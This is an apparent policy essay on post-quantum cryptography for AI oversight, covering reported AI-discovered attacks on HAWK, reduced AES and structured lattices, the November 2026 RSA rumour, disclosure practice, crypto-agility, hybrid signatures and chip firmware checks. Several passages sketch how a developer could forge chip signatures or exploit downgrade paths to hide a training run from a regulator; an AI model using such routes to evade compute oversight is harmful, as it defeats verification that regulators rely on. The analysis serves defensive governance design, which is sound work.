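Quantum computers already threaten encrypted messages, because an eavesdropper can record them now and decrypt them once a powerful enough machine exists. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are recording messages for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The damage depends on how long the contents matter. A training schedule from 2026 may not matter in 2035, but the weights of a model in military use or the layout of a secure data centre could still be sensitive.

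A signature is safe until someone can run the attack, and reports that already have an independent date by then remain good evidence.

Websites and browsers have therefore started with encryption. By December 2026, 73% of human traffic on Cloudflare's network used post-quantum encryption, according to the company. Signatures may be just as urgent for AI chips, because a chip sold in 2027 may still be running in 2034 with a signature check that nobody can change. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust are particularly hard to update, so new devices without quantum-resistant protection may need expensive replacement.

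### The attacks Anthropic published in July 2026

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found new attacks on two well-known cryptographic designs. The model had already discovered programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, which their maintainers could patch. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes weaknesses in the algorithms themselves.

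The more serious attack was on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. In May, NIST moved nine candidates to the third round of a competition for additional signatures, and HAWK was the only lattice-based scheme among them (The Hacker News, 2026). HAWK's private key amounts to a hidden transformation between two lattices. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker find the key by searching a lattice of about half the dimension. They said this did not affect HAWK at the time, but Claude later found a usable symmetry.

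The attack reduced the expected work of recovering a HAWK-256 key from 2^64 to 2^38 operations, a factor of about 67 million. HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers published as a target for attackers. Attacks on the larger versions meant for real use remain impractical, according to Anthropic, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended strength, and its main attraction had been efficiency. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme from the competition.

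Finding and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The supervising researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly advised on how to organise the work. Several copies of the model worked together. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another pursued it and eventually convinced the first.

The second attack was on AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. Earlier attacks build an enormous table of intermediate results and search it for a match. At one stage they try 256 possible values and look up each one. Claude devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256, so one lookup is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but other savings made the whole attack 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor, depending on how one measures the running time.

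Even so, the attacker must get someone to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the same key. This would take about 2 × 10^15 years at ten gigabytes a second. Anthropic also described two attacks on reduced versions of other ciphers, which it had examined less thoroughly.

| Target | Version attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack | Did anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | HAWK-256, a practice target | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations | Yes |
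| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Needed 2^105 chosen messages | Needs the same messages, but 200 to 800 times less work | No, far too large |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2^98 message pairs and 2^86 operations | Under 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop | Yes |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 rounds | Over 2^70 message pairs and 2^90 decryptions | "Practical", without published figures | Not stated |

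Claude also sped up attacks on SHA-1 and on Poseidon, a hash function designed for use inside zero-knowledge proofs, by a factor of up to ten. These gains are small, but Poseidon has had far less scrutiny than SHA-2, and a proof system that depends on Poseidon would inherit any weakness in it.

Candidates also failed in NIST's earlier competition, but HAWK had survived two years of expert review before an attack that cost about as much as a junior engineer's annual salary ended its candidacy. A regulator assessing a new algorithm now has to ask what tools its reviewers used as well as how many years they spent. The evidence about established ciphers is more reassuring, since Claude spent about a week on AES and its attack still fell three rounds short of the full cipher.

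### A rumour about RSA

In November 2026 many people came to believe that an AI company had broken RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces the story to a comment on 24 November by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas. He wrote that he had heard many rumours of a fast factoring method at OpenAI or Anthropic but did not know how much to believe them. He later crossed the comment out. Four days after Aaronson's comment, an app developer wrote that a leading AI company had reportedly cracked 2,048-bit RSA, and Elon Musk replied that he had "heard this from a few people". Germany's cybersecurity agency began examining the claim.

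No company had said that it could break RSA-2048, and what was publicly known was much more modest. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* recounts that in September Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number. The factoring took thousands of powerful chips about ten days and produced no faster method. By the standard formula for the best known method, factoring a 2,048-bit number would take roughly 35 billion times as much work, or about a billion years on the same chips.

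### The lattice papers of November 2026

Some of the speculation stems from a result published on 30 November, when Anthropic released four papers on lattices and credited the findings to an unreleased Claude model. The main paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems related to ML-KEM, NIST's standard for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, one of its standards for signatures. The algorithm eventually becomes faster than any earlier method as the lattices grow in a certain way, but it is far slower at the sizes people use.

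Two invented formulas show how both can be true. Suppose an old attack takes 2^(*n*/8) steps on a lattice of size *n* and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³). When *n* is 1,024, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1000. When *n* is 32,768, the old attack takes 2^4096 steps and the new one takes 2^3375. The new attack eventually becomes faster, but only at sizes where neither attack is feasible.

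Stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA use more blocks, but each block's mathematical degree stays fixed at 256. According to COINTURK's *Bitcoin’i kuantum çağında hangi imza koruyacak?*, the new algorithm gains its advantage when the degree rises. A designer who had planned to strengthen a scheme with higher-degree blocks would now get less security than expected.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, published an assessment the same day, calling the scale of the attack "galactic". The attack would need more than 2^1000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gave the figure as a number of qubits, which would be just as unattainable.

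The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group nevertheless expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and said the important question was whether the improvements could ever reduce the computation needed to break the real standards. Its members largely agreed on the prospects. In The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, the IBM cryptographer Vadim Lyubashevsky says that others may improve the algorithm but that it remains very far from a practical attack.

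Anthropic said that the result reduced its long-term confidence in structured lattices, though it still considered the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no improved attacks using ordinary computers on widely used lattice schemes. Hash-based signatures such as SLH-DSA, another NIST standard, are unaffected.

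The result bears on an earlier defence of using ML-KEM without a second algorithm, which the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) quoted in June. The defender argued that no known attack exploited the structure of ML-KEM's lattices at the sizes in use, which is still true. The defender also cited a proof that ties ML-KEM's security to other lattice problems, but that proof applies only as the lattices grow without limit. Someone who accepts such a proof as evidence for a scheme can hardly dismiss a new attack because it, too, matters only in the limit. The attack weakens the theoretical case for structured lattices but leaves the practical case, which comes from years of failed attacks at real sizes, almost unchanged.

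### How researchers check a claimed break

An attack is easy to check if it can be run. For example, anyone can choose a random HAWK-256 key and see whether the published code recovers it. Nobody can run the AES attack, so it has to be checked as a mathematical argument. Claude devised it in a week, but two researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

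The day after the July results, Matthew Green wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering that checking is the new bottleneck. In his experience, models are good at producing real results but even better at producing plausible false ones. Even when Lean has verified a proof, a person has to confirm that the theorem is the one that matters. Anthropic published Lean proofs of the main claims in its lattice paper. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out that such findings are hard to verify because the quantum computers they assume do not exist.

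In 2024, public checking found an error in a claimed quantum attack on lattice problems within eight days. On 10 April the cryptographer Yilei Chen posted a paper claiming a quantum algorithm that would solve an important class of these problems in a feasible number of steps. Unlike Anthropic's algorithm, it also covered unstructured lattices. It would have removed much of the reason for trusting lattices, though it would not have broken ML-KEM at its actual settings. Experts worked through the algorithm's nine steps, and on 18 April Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error in the last one. Chen said he did not know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim.

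Checking took eight days because Chen had published every step and many specialists dropped their other work to read it. They could not have checked a secret result this way, or kept up with ten such papers a week. Discussing the episode, Schneier on Security's *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) noted that researchers had spent decades attacking lattices with ordinary computers but much less time on quantum attacks. Anthropic's main result came from that less explored area.

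For a regulator, the eight days in April 2024 were a small rehearsal for a real break in lattice-based cryptography. It would have been a mistake to reject lattice-based evidence on the first day, or to treat the claim as harmless before anyone had checked it. While such a claim is being checked, a sensible response is to keep collecting evidence, timestamp it with a hash-based scheme and postpone irreversible decisions.

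### The US government's warnings in December 2026

On 2 December the NSA told those responsible for national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It cited quantum computers and discoveries that leading AI companies had disclosed to the government, and said these threats together were significant. It did not identify the companies or say what they had found. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director said that recent advances in AI "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

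The two statements are compatible. An attack would not be both an immediate and a widespread threat if it affected only a little-used algorithm, cost more than anyone but a state could pay, or needed several more years of work. British and German authorities also said they saw no immediate threat.

It is unclear whether the unnamed discoveries are the lattice results. Some news reports connect the two, but the lattice papers concern the algorithms that the NSA wants people to adopt, so they would be an odd reason to speed up adoption. The advice would make more sense if the discoveries weakened RSA or elliptic curves, though this is only an inference from what the agency recommended. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that companies had been briefed on information they could not yet make public, and added, "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." His remark suggests that something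 remains undisclosed, but it doesn't show how serious it is.

Warnings without details can also do harm. On 3 December the price of Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell by nearly 14%, although nobody had published a new attack on it. Parties to an AI agreement could react the same way to a warning about the signatures on their chips.

### Whether public-key cryptography can last

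Green doubts that more intelligence alone will break symmetric ciphers, because their designers can pile up messy operations until nobody can untangle them. Public-key cryptography, by contrast, needs a problem that is easy in one direction and hard in the other, with a secret shortcut for the key's owner. People have found only a handful of such problems, and the regularity that makes the shortcut possible may also help an attacker. He thinks too few people have studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. The HAWK attack worries him because it required only a more thorough use of known tools, not new mathematics.

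In the worst case, every such problem turns out to be easy. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described several possible worlds, any of which might be ours. In the one he called Minicrypt, public-key encryption is impossible, but one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, still exist. Green is generally hopeful and mentions Minicrypt only as an exception. AI oversight would lose less in Minicrypt than one might expect.

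| Oversight tool | Would it survive in Minicrypt? |
|---|---|
| Signed chip reports and certificates | Yes, because one-way functions are enough to build signatures |
| Commitments and basic zero-knowledge proofs | Yes |
| Tamper-evident logs and short hash-based proofs | Yes, if collision-resistant hash functions also exist |
| Encrypted reports | Only between parties that have already shared a secret key |
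| Homomorphic encryption, and general secure computation between a developer and a regulator alone | No |

Unlike millions of strangers on the internet, a regulator and a developer could exchange secret keys in person, as diplomats and armies have long done. The main loss for oversight would be the ability to run a secret test on a secret model without trusted hardware or a third party.

The published evidence does not suggest that this world is close. Anthropic's lattice papers strengthened the case for one family of public-key problems, and no published AI result improves on known attacks against RSA-2048 or the usual elliptic curves on ordinary computers. Even if every known public-key scheme failed, someone might still be able to invent another. But these are only the results that companies chose to publish, and the NSA says there are more.

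Wetmore, who works for the security company Entrust, argues that HAWK's failure is encouraging because the review process caught a weak scheme before anyone depended on it. Entrust has a commercial interest in people trusting the new algorithms, but others agree with him. The MIT cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan told NPR that only attacks by the best AI models would make people trust cryptography more. Green considers the timing fortunate, since the world is only now choosing replacements for RSA and elliptic curves.

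This argument is sound for candidates such as HAWK but weaker for algorithms already built into chips, because people already rely on those by the time an attack is found. Anthropic itself expects models to find dormant weaknesses in some of the many ciphers that have had little scrutiny. The review process also depended on the company with the most capable model looking for a flaw in HAWK and reporting it.

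### When the companies under oversight find the breaks

So far, Anthropic has disclosed its results in stages. It shared its attack on HAWK with the scheme's designers in June, and consulted the US government and industry before publishing in July. It shared the lattice results with several cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, and also gave drafts to the US government. The researchers who found the flaw in Estonia's identity cards disclosed it in a similar way, but they had no motive to forge signatures with it.

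An AI company subject to a limit on training compute would benefit from breaking the cryptography used to check its compliance. If its model found a way to forge the signatures of AI chips, the company could use the method to hide a training run. The check would therefore be most likely to fail for the companies with the strongest models, which are also the ones the regulator most needs to check.

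There is no public evidence that any company has done this. The attacks Anthropic has published would not help anyone forge a report, so its openness about them does not show how a company would handle an attack that would. Anthropic itself says that academia, government and industry need to work out how researchers should respond if a model finds a flaw with immediate practical effects.

If the company tells only its own government about the flaw, officials can repair important systems before criminals learn of it. But in an international agreement, this would also give one side the means to forge evidence or read its rival's reports. After the announcements of 2 December, a government outside the United States could reasonably suspect that Washington knew of a weakness that other governments did not. Washington would have trouble proving that it didn't intend to use the weakness, even if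 that were true.

If a method is published immediately, attackers could use it before anyone has replaced the algorithm. Delay also has drawbacks. During the long silence in November, the public was guessing about RSA while Anthropic's drafts circulated among cryptographers. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, asked why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure people. Ciaran Martin, formerly of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the episode "a clown show" because the AI companies had said nothing.

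Keeping an attack secret also creates a risk that someone will steal it. A company that stores an unpublished attack has to protect it from intelligence agencies, and in 2026 several AI companies had trouble securing their own systems. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told CBS News that the companies had disclosed their findings responsibly but must now secure their models like national security assets.

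An independent panel could receive findings that neither the public nor a rival should see immediately. The Cryptography Incident Review Group says it already advises on how to disclose a break, but it is a voluntary group of researchers and can only assess what companies choose to show it. An oversight agreement could require developers to tell a panel chosen by all parties about any attack on the algorithms the agreement relies on. A developer that intended to cheat would ignore the rule, but others could treat concealment as a violation in itself, and employees would have a clear duty to report it.

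A developer could also publish a commitment to each finding on the day of the discovery, so that when the finding came out, everyone could see how long the developer had kept it secret. The commitment would need to include a random number to prevent others from guessing the finding, as an incident during the November scare showed. Kobeissi posted a plain hash of the title of Anthropic's paper to prove that he had seen the paper. Less than an hour later, someone replied with a title that gave the same hash, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026).

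Failed attacks are also useful to a regulator. If a company spends $1 million trying to break a signature scheme and fails, that is better evidence of the scheme's strength than another year with no reported attacks. The review group urged AI companies to work with the wider cryptographic community. CryptanalysisBench, a set of test ciphers that Anthropic built with three universities, lets outsiders compare how well different models attack them.

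A regulator could also search for weaknesses itself. The HAWK attack cost about $100,000, a small sum for a government. But Anthropic had not released Claude Mythos Preview to the public when the model found the attack, so a regulator would have needed Anthropic's permission to run the same search with it. If a regulator gets access later than the developer, or only to a weaker version, the developer can still find a break first.

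## Replacing algorithms: crypto-agility and its limits

Learning that an algorithm has been broken helps a regulator only if its chips, logs and software can switch to another one. Crypto-agility is the ability to do this without rebuilding the system. The NIST paper *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the capabilities needed to replace and adapt algorithms in protocols, software, hardware and infrastructure "while preserving security and ongoing operations".

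Past replacements have been slow. NIST standardised AES in 2001 to replace Triple DES, which was a stopgap, but many applications kept using Triple DES until NIST disallowed it in 2024.

### How a replacement works

Suppose the regulator in the compute example wants to replace elliptic-curve signatures with ML-DSA. It starts with an inventory of every place where the system uses cryptography, because one forgotten use can leave an opening. The inventory might look like this:

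| Use | Algorithm today | What a replacement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware check in the chip's permanent code | Elliptic curve or RSA | A new chip |
| Signatures on usage reports | Elliptic curve | New firmware and a new key in every chip |
| Manufacturer's certificates | Elliptic curve | A new root key and a new certificate for every chip |
| Encrypted connection to the regulator | Elliptic curve, often combined with ML-KEM | Usually a software update or a change of settings |
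| Fingerprints in the log | SHA-256 | New software for new entries, renewal for old ones |

Large organisations often lack such a list. The news site MeriTalk reports that the US Government Accountability Office examined 24 major federal agencies and found that none had fully completed three basic preparations: an inventory of vulnerable cryptography, an estimate of the funding needed, and tests of the new algorithms. The office published the findings in October 2026, but the audit dates from 2025 or earlier, so some agencies may have completed them since. In MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the security company QuSecure attributes the difficulty partly to applications and devices that each come with their own cryptography. An AI regulator has an easier task if only a few companies make the chips it monitors.

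Each report also needs a label that identifies the algorithms it uses. Without labels, according to Barker and colleagues, changing an algorithm requires a new version of the whole protocol, which takes standards bodies considerable effort. Designers can label each algorithm separately or give each combination one label. Four signature schemes, three hash functions and three ciphers would need 10 separate labels or 36 combined ones. Separate labels are simpler to extend, but the software then has to determine which combinations are safe. In either case, the signature should cover the label so that nobody can change it unnoticed.

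Some standards bodies keep their list of required algorithms in a companion document, which they can revise without reopening the main protocol. A treaty could do the same with a technical annex.

The regulator's software must be able to check ML-DSA signatures before any chip sends one, so the system supports both schemes for a time. Each chip generates an ML-DSA key pair and signs the new public key with its old private key. The manufacturer can then tell which chip the new key belongs to and issue a certificate for it. This has to happen before the old scheme is broken. Afterwards, a forger could enrol a false key in the same way, and someone would have to identify each chip by other means.

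The parties can set one date for everyone to switch or let each site choose its own. Barker and colleagues warn that nobody knows exactly who still depends on an old algorithm, or can be certain that removing it is safe. A regulator with a list of chips is in a better position than most, because it can see which chips have not yet sent a report signed with ML-DSA. The replacement is complete when the regulator refuses reports that carry only the old signature.

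### Downgrade attacks and the need for an end date

Two computers usually begin a connection by comparing lists of the algorithms they support. In a downgrade attack, an attacker between them alters the lists so that the computers choose a weak algorithm the attacker can break. The standard defence is to authenticate the lists, but the algorithm used for this must be at least as strong as the strongest one listed, or the attacker can forge the authentication.

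This defence assumes that both ends of the connection are honest. In AI oversight, a developer who can forge elliptic-curve signatures could tell the regulator that its chips do not support ML-DSA yet, and authenticating the connection would not expose the lie. ML-DSA adds no protection until the regulator stops accepting elliptic-curve signatures on their own, because until then a developer can cheat by forging only the elliptic-curve signature.

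Old algorithms tend to stay in use after they become insecure because whoever removes them risks cutting off someone who still depends on them. Web browsers supported the weak cipher RC4 until an engineer, Andrei Popov, led a campaign against it. Certificates cause longer delays because an authority's own certificate may have to last for decades, and anyone who stops accepting its algorithm also rejects every certificate the authority has signed. The NSA's advisory of December 2026 therefore warns organisations not to leave old settings switched on after an upgrade, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*.

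After the end date, the regulator can let old chips keep running and treat their chip-hours as unaccounted for. If 1,000 of the 20,000 chips miss the deadline, they could provide 720,000 chip-hours in thirty days, about a tenth of what a training run at the threshold needs. The regulator could tolerate that for a few months, but within ten months the unverified chips could complete such a run.

### Hybrid schemes

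A hybrid scheme combines two algorithms so that security survives if either one holds. To agree on an encryption key, two computers run both methods, obtain two secrets *K*₁ and *K*₂, and derive the key they will use from both:

*K* = H(*K*₁, *K*₂, *t*),

where *t* is a record of the messages they exchanged. An attacker who has broken the first method knows *K*₁ but still cannot calculate *K*. In a hybrid signature, the signer signs the same report with two independent keys, and the verifier accepts it only if both signatures are valid.

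If each algorithm had a 10% chance of failing during the life of the evidence, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1%. Whether the failures are independent depends on the pair. The common hybrid on the internet today combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography (PQC)* describes it as the safer path in case of an unexpected breakthrough against ML-KEM. The hybrid is safer if the attack runs on ordinary computers, like the one that broke SIKE. It would not help against a quantum attack on ML-KEM, such as a greatly improved version of the algorithm Anthropic published in November, because a machine able to run that attack could also break the elliptic curve.

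NPR reports that the Cryptography Incident Review Group responded to Anthropic's result by recommending hybrids "based on different mathematical foundations". For signatures, NIST's standards already allow pairing ML-DSA with the hash-based SLH-DSA, neither of which depends on elliptic curves. Crypto-agility is of little use without a second algorithm to switch to, and the choice is narrower for key agreement. In 2025 NIST selected HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM, and planned to finish the standard in 2027. According to The Free Press Journal, the review group asked NIST to prioritise standardising more varied public-key systems, even if they are somewhat less efficient.

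Adding an elliptic curve to a post-quantum scheme takes little extra data. In the usual combination, the curve adds 32 bytes to each side's message, while ML-KEM adds more than 1,000. The main objections to such hybrids concern complexity. Barker and colleagues point out that a hybrid can be harder to analyse than either of its parts, and that users may face another migration when they drop the older algorithm. Hybrid signatures may also need a new root of trust, which is expensive to deploy and would have to change again later. Two separate certificate chains, one for each algorithm, avoid the second change because an authority can stop issuing certificates under the old root and leave the new one in place. However, verifiers then have two chains to check.

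With a hybrid signature, a bug in either scheme's software can also cause the system to reject a genuine report. For a regulator, this is less dangerous than accepting a forgery, provided the developer can fix the bug and sign the report again.

Official advice on hybrids differs. NIST says they should be temporary because of their complexity, cost and possible security risks, according to MeriTalk. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also treats them as an interim measure. The French and German cybersecurity agencies have recommended them more strongly, though both accept hash-based signatures on their own. The NSA's standard suite of algorithms does not require hybrids, but its December advisory directs organisations to hybrid key agreement for web connections. Much of this advice is for organisations that can update their software when something goes wrong. The case for a hybrid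 is stronger for a developer's encrypted reports than for an ordinary web page, because the reports may have to stay secret for decades and cannot be protected again after someone has copied them.

### How much time a migration needs

The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the timing problem as an inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secure, *y* the number of years the migration will take, and *z* the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. If

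*x* + *y* > *z*,

some data will lose its protection too early. The reason is that people go on using the old algorithm for *y* years, and the last data they protect with it must then hold for another *x*.

Suppose a migration starts at the end of 2026 and finishes at the end of 2031, and evidence must stand for ten years. Then *x* + *y* is 15, and any break before the end of 2041 puts some of that evidence at risk. A slower migration makes that date later. NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years from a standard's publication to its full integration into information systems. It published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024, so at that pace the current transition would end between 2034 and 2044. Evidence that must stand for ten years would then be at risk from a break as late as 2054.

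Nobody knows *z*, but a regulator can attach probabilities to it. If the chance of a practical break were 3% a year, the chance of one would be about 14% within five years and 37% within 15. For signed reports, the regulator can bring its risk close to the 14% figure by renewing timestamps with a hash-based scheme before a break, because the dated evidence then no longer depends on the old signature. It can't reduce the risk this way for encrypted reports that an opponent has already recorded.

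For a chip whose signature check is permanent, *x* is the time the chip stays in use. If a manufacturer sold its last chip with a vulnerable check at the end of 2028 and the chip ran for seven years, a break before the end of 2035 would affect it.

### Official schedules

NIST completed its transition plan, IR 8547, on 27 October 2026. The plan will "deprecate" RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 and "disallow" them after 2035. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, users may keep a deprecated method if they assess and accept the risk, while a disallowed one is prohibited for the stated purpose.

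Important federal systems have earlier deadlines. The White House issued Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), on 22 June. Within days, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) followed with memorandum M-26-15, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). It told civilian agencies to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030 and gave them 120 days to submit a plan. According to HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*, the memorandum divides the work into five phases up to 2035 and includes guidance on hybrids and crypto-agility.

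National security systems follow the NSA's Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which specifies the largest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives the dates for new and old equipment.

| Schedule | Applies to | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| NIST IR 8547 | Users of NIST's standards | Old public-key methods deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
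| Executive Order 14412 and M-26-15 | Civilian federal agencies | Priority systems: key agreement by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031. Other systems: 2035 |
| CNSA 2.0 | US national security systems | New commercial products must comply from 2027; old ones that cannot are due to go by 2030 |
| UK NCSC timeline | Mainly large organisations and critical infrastructure | Plan by 2028, highest-priority work by 2031, completion by 2035 |
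| EU roadmap | Member states | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, medium-risk uses by 2035 |

In most of these schedules, the priority work ends within about seven years of the first standards, faster than the transitions NIST describes. Some evidence suggests that software can change that quickly. By late October 2025, 14 months after NIST published ML-KEM, Cloudflare found post-quantum encryption on more than half of the human traffic it handled. But that change was unusually easy because a few companies control most browsers and large servers, had tested earlier versions for years, and can update their software automatically. Cloudflare aims to replace signatures as well, across all its products, by 2029.

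The US deadlines apply to government systems, not private developers' data centres. They could still influence AI chips, because manufacturers that want to sell to the government have a reason to make their chips compliant. A regulator that needs chips to comply sooner would have to set its own deadline in its rules.

### Signature checks that nobody can update

MeriTalk reports that, according to NIST, a device must be able to check quantum-resistant signatures from the start if it will stay in service for many years and the code for its first signature check is permanent.

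Some chips have room for several firmware keys and can permanently disable one that leaks. A chip with four keys can survive the theft of three. But if all four use the same algorithm, breaking that algorithm defeats them all at once. The instruction to replace an algorithm also comes in a signed update, so the chip must receive it before the old algorithm is broken or be able to check it with a different one.

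The permanent check should use the most conservative algorithm available, which for now is a hash-based signature. Secure boot already relies on a hash function to fingerprint the firmware, so the regulator has to make almost no additional mathematical assumptions. The main drawback of hash-based signatures is their large size.

| Scheme | What it rests on | Signature | Public key | Signatures for a month of hourly reports from 20,000 chips |
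|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes | 32 bytes | 0.9 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | Structured lattices | 2,420 bytes | 1,312 bytes | 35 GB |
| SLH-DSA-128s | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 113 GB |

Regenscheid (2026), of NIST, expects larger signatures to cause difficulty where bandwidth is scarce, as in satellite navigation or communication between vehicles. Bandwidth is not scarce in a data centre, and storing even 113 gigabytes a month is trivial there. A 7,856-byte signature also adds little to a firmware file of several megabytes.

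Speed is a more serious limit for some uses. SLH-DSA-128s needs about two million hash computations to sign and only about two thousand to check. That suits firmware, which the manufacturer signs once and the chip checks at every start. It would be too slow for signing replies during a location check. At ten million hashes a second, a signature would take a fifth of a second, which would add 30,000 kilometres to the measured radius, more than the distance between any two points on Earth. The chip could avoid this delay by choosing a secret number and signing the number's hash before the check. During the check, it would reply at once with a hash of the secret and the landmark's challenge, then reveal the secret so that the landmark could confirm the reply.

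In small circuits, the constraint is the number of transistors. The licensing design that Ansari describes allows each security block fewer than 40,000. Ordinary on-chip memory uses six transistors per bit, so just holding an ML-DSA-44 signature would take about 116,000 transistors. A block would have to process the signature in pieces, or many blocks would have to share one larger verifier. Sharing a verifier would bring back the single point of failure that the design is meant to avoid.

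CNSA 2.0 includes two older hash-based schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing firmware. Their signatures can be much shorter than SLH-DSA's, but each private key consists of many one-time keys, and the signer must never use one twice. A manufacturer that restored its signing computer from an old backup might reuse a one-time key, which would make forgery possible. SLH-DSA removes that risk but is slower and has larger signatures. In April 2026 NIST published a draft, listed on its *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page, that adds versions of SLH-DSA for keys that sign only a limited number of times. Firmware keys fit that description because a manufacturer issues far fewer updates than a chip issues reports.

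AI chip makers have started to prepare. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia founded the project behind Caliptra, one of the open-source roots of trust that Ansari suggests as a starting point. The second version of Caliptra, announced in 2024, adds circuits for ML-DSA. Its start-up code is designed to check two signatures on the firmware, one based on elliptic curves and the other either ML-DSA or LMS. With LMS, this hybrid remains secure even if both elliptic curves and lattices fail. But a shared design does not show what a particular product contains. A regulator would need each manufacturer to declare which algorithm its permanent code uses, and would have to test samples to confirm the declaration.

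Other commitments are more general. CBS News reported that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all design AI chips, were among the companies that promised in December to support the change "across the internet", but the promise does not specify what they will build into their chips. The Block reported that the US government said it would coordinate with semiconductor manufacturers, among others, to speed up the migration.

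### Who may order a change

Changing the algorithm in a working chip requires the manufacturer to sign new firmware. A regulator can stop accepting the old signatures, but unless the manufacturer issues an update, the only effect is that honest reports no longer count. The manufacturer's own government could also tell it to refuse to sign the update. Because anyone who can sign firmware can also install other code, crypto-agility gives more power to whoever controls updates.

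Governments have settled this question only within their own borders. Under the executive order, the OMB and the National Cyber Director lead the American migration, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Coordination between countries is looser. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Advancing a Coordinated Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), written for the financial sector, states that it does not set guidance or regulatory expectations. The separate G7 Cybersecurity Working Group brings together agencies from seven allied countries and the European Commission. China belongs to neither group and began its own search for post-quantum algorithms in 2025.

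In an agreement between rivals, each side must accept the new algorithm, and each has reason to distrust the other's proposals. The United States did not explain the change that strengthened DES or the numbers that apparently gave the NSA a backdoor into Dual_EC_DRBG. A rival looking only at the proposals could not easily have told the good advice from the bad. The NSA's advice of December 2026 is hard to judge for the same reason, because the agency cited discoveries that it did not describe.

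A hybrid signature can make agreement easier. Each side chooses one algorithm, and a report counts only if both signatures are valid. If the chip uses independent keys and separate code for each algorithm, a weak choice by one side cannot make the combined signature easier to forge than the other side's choice alone. Each state then has to trust only its own algorithm and the chip that runs both. The parties could handle replacements the same way, letting any party add a signature on request but requiring general consent to remove one. A state could accept an addition without learning why its rival wanted it. Removing the old signature would not be very urgent, because a broken signature does no harm as long as the verifier also requires a secure one.

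Adding an algorithm still requires new firmware, so all parties would need to inspect the code and confirm that the update changed nothing else. Every chip would also need enough spare memory and processing power. The NSA includes both in its definition of agility, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. If the chips lack that capacity when the parties sign an agreement, the parties cannot add it to those chips later.

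The agreement also has to specify what happens if a party refuses to add a new algorithm. If the existing algorithms remain accepted, a state that has secretly broken them can block their replacement and keep forging reports. If each algorithm expires on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, a state that wants to escape monitoring can refuse to renew and leave the chips without an accepted signature. Expiry is the safer default for the verifier because the other parties can see a refusal and respond to it, but may never discover the forgeries.

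## Layered oversight and fallback when cryptography fails

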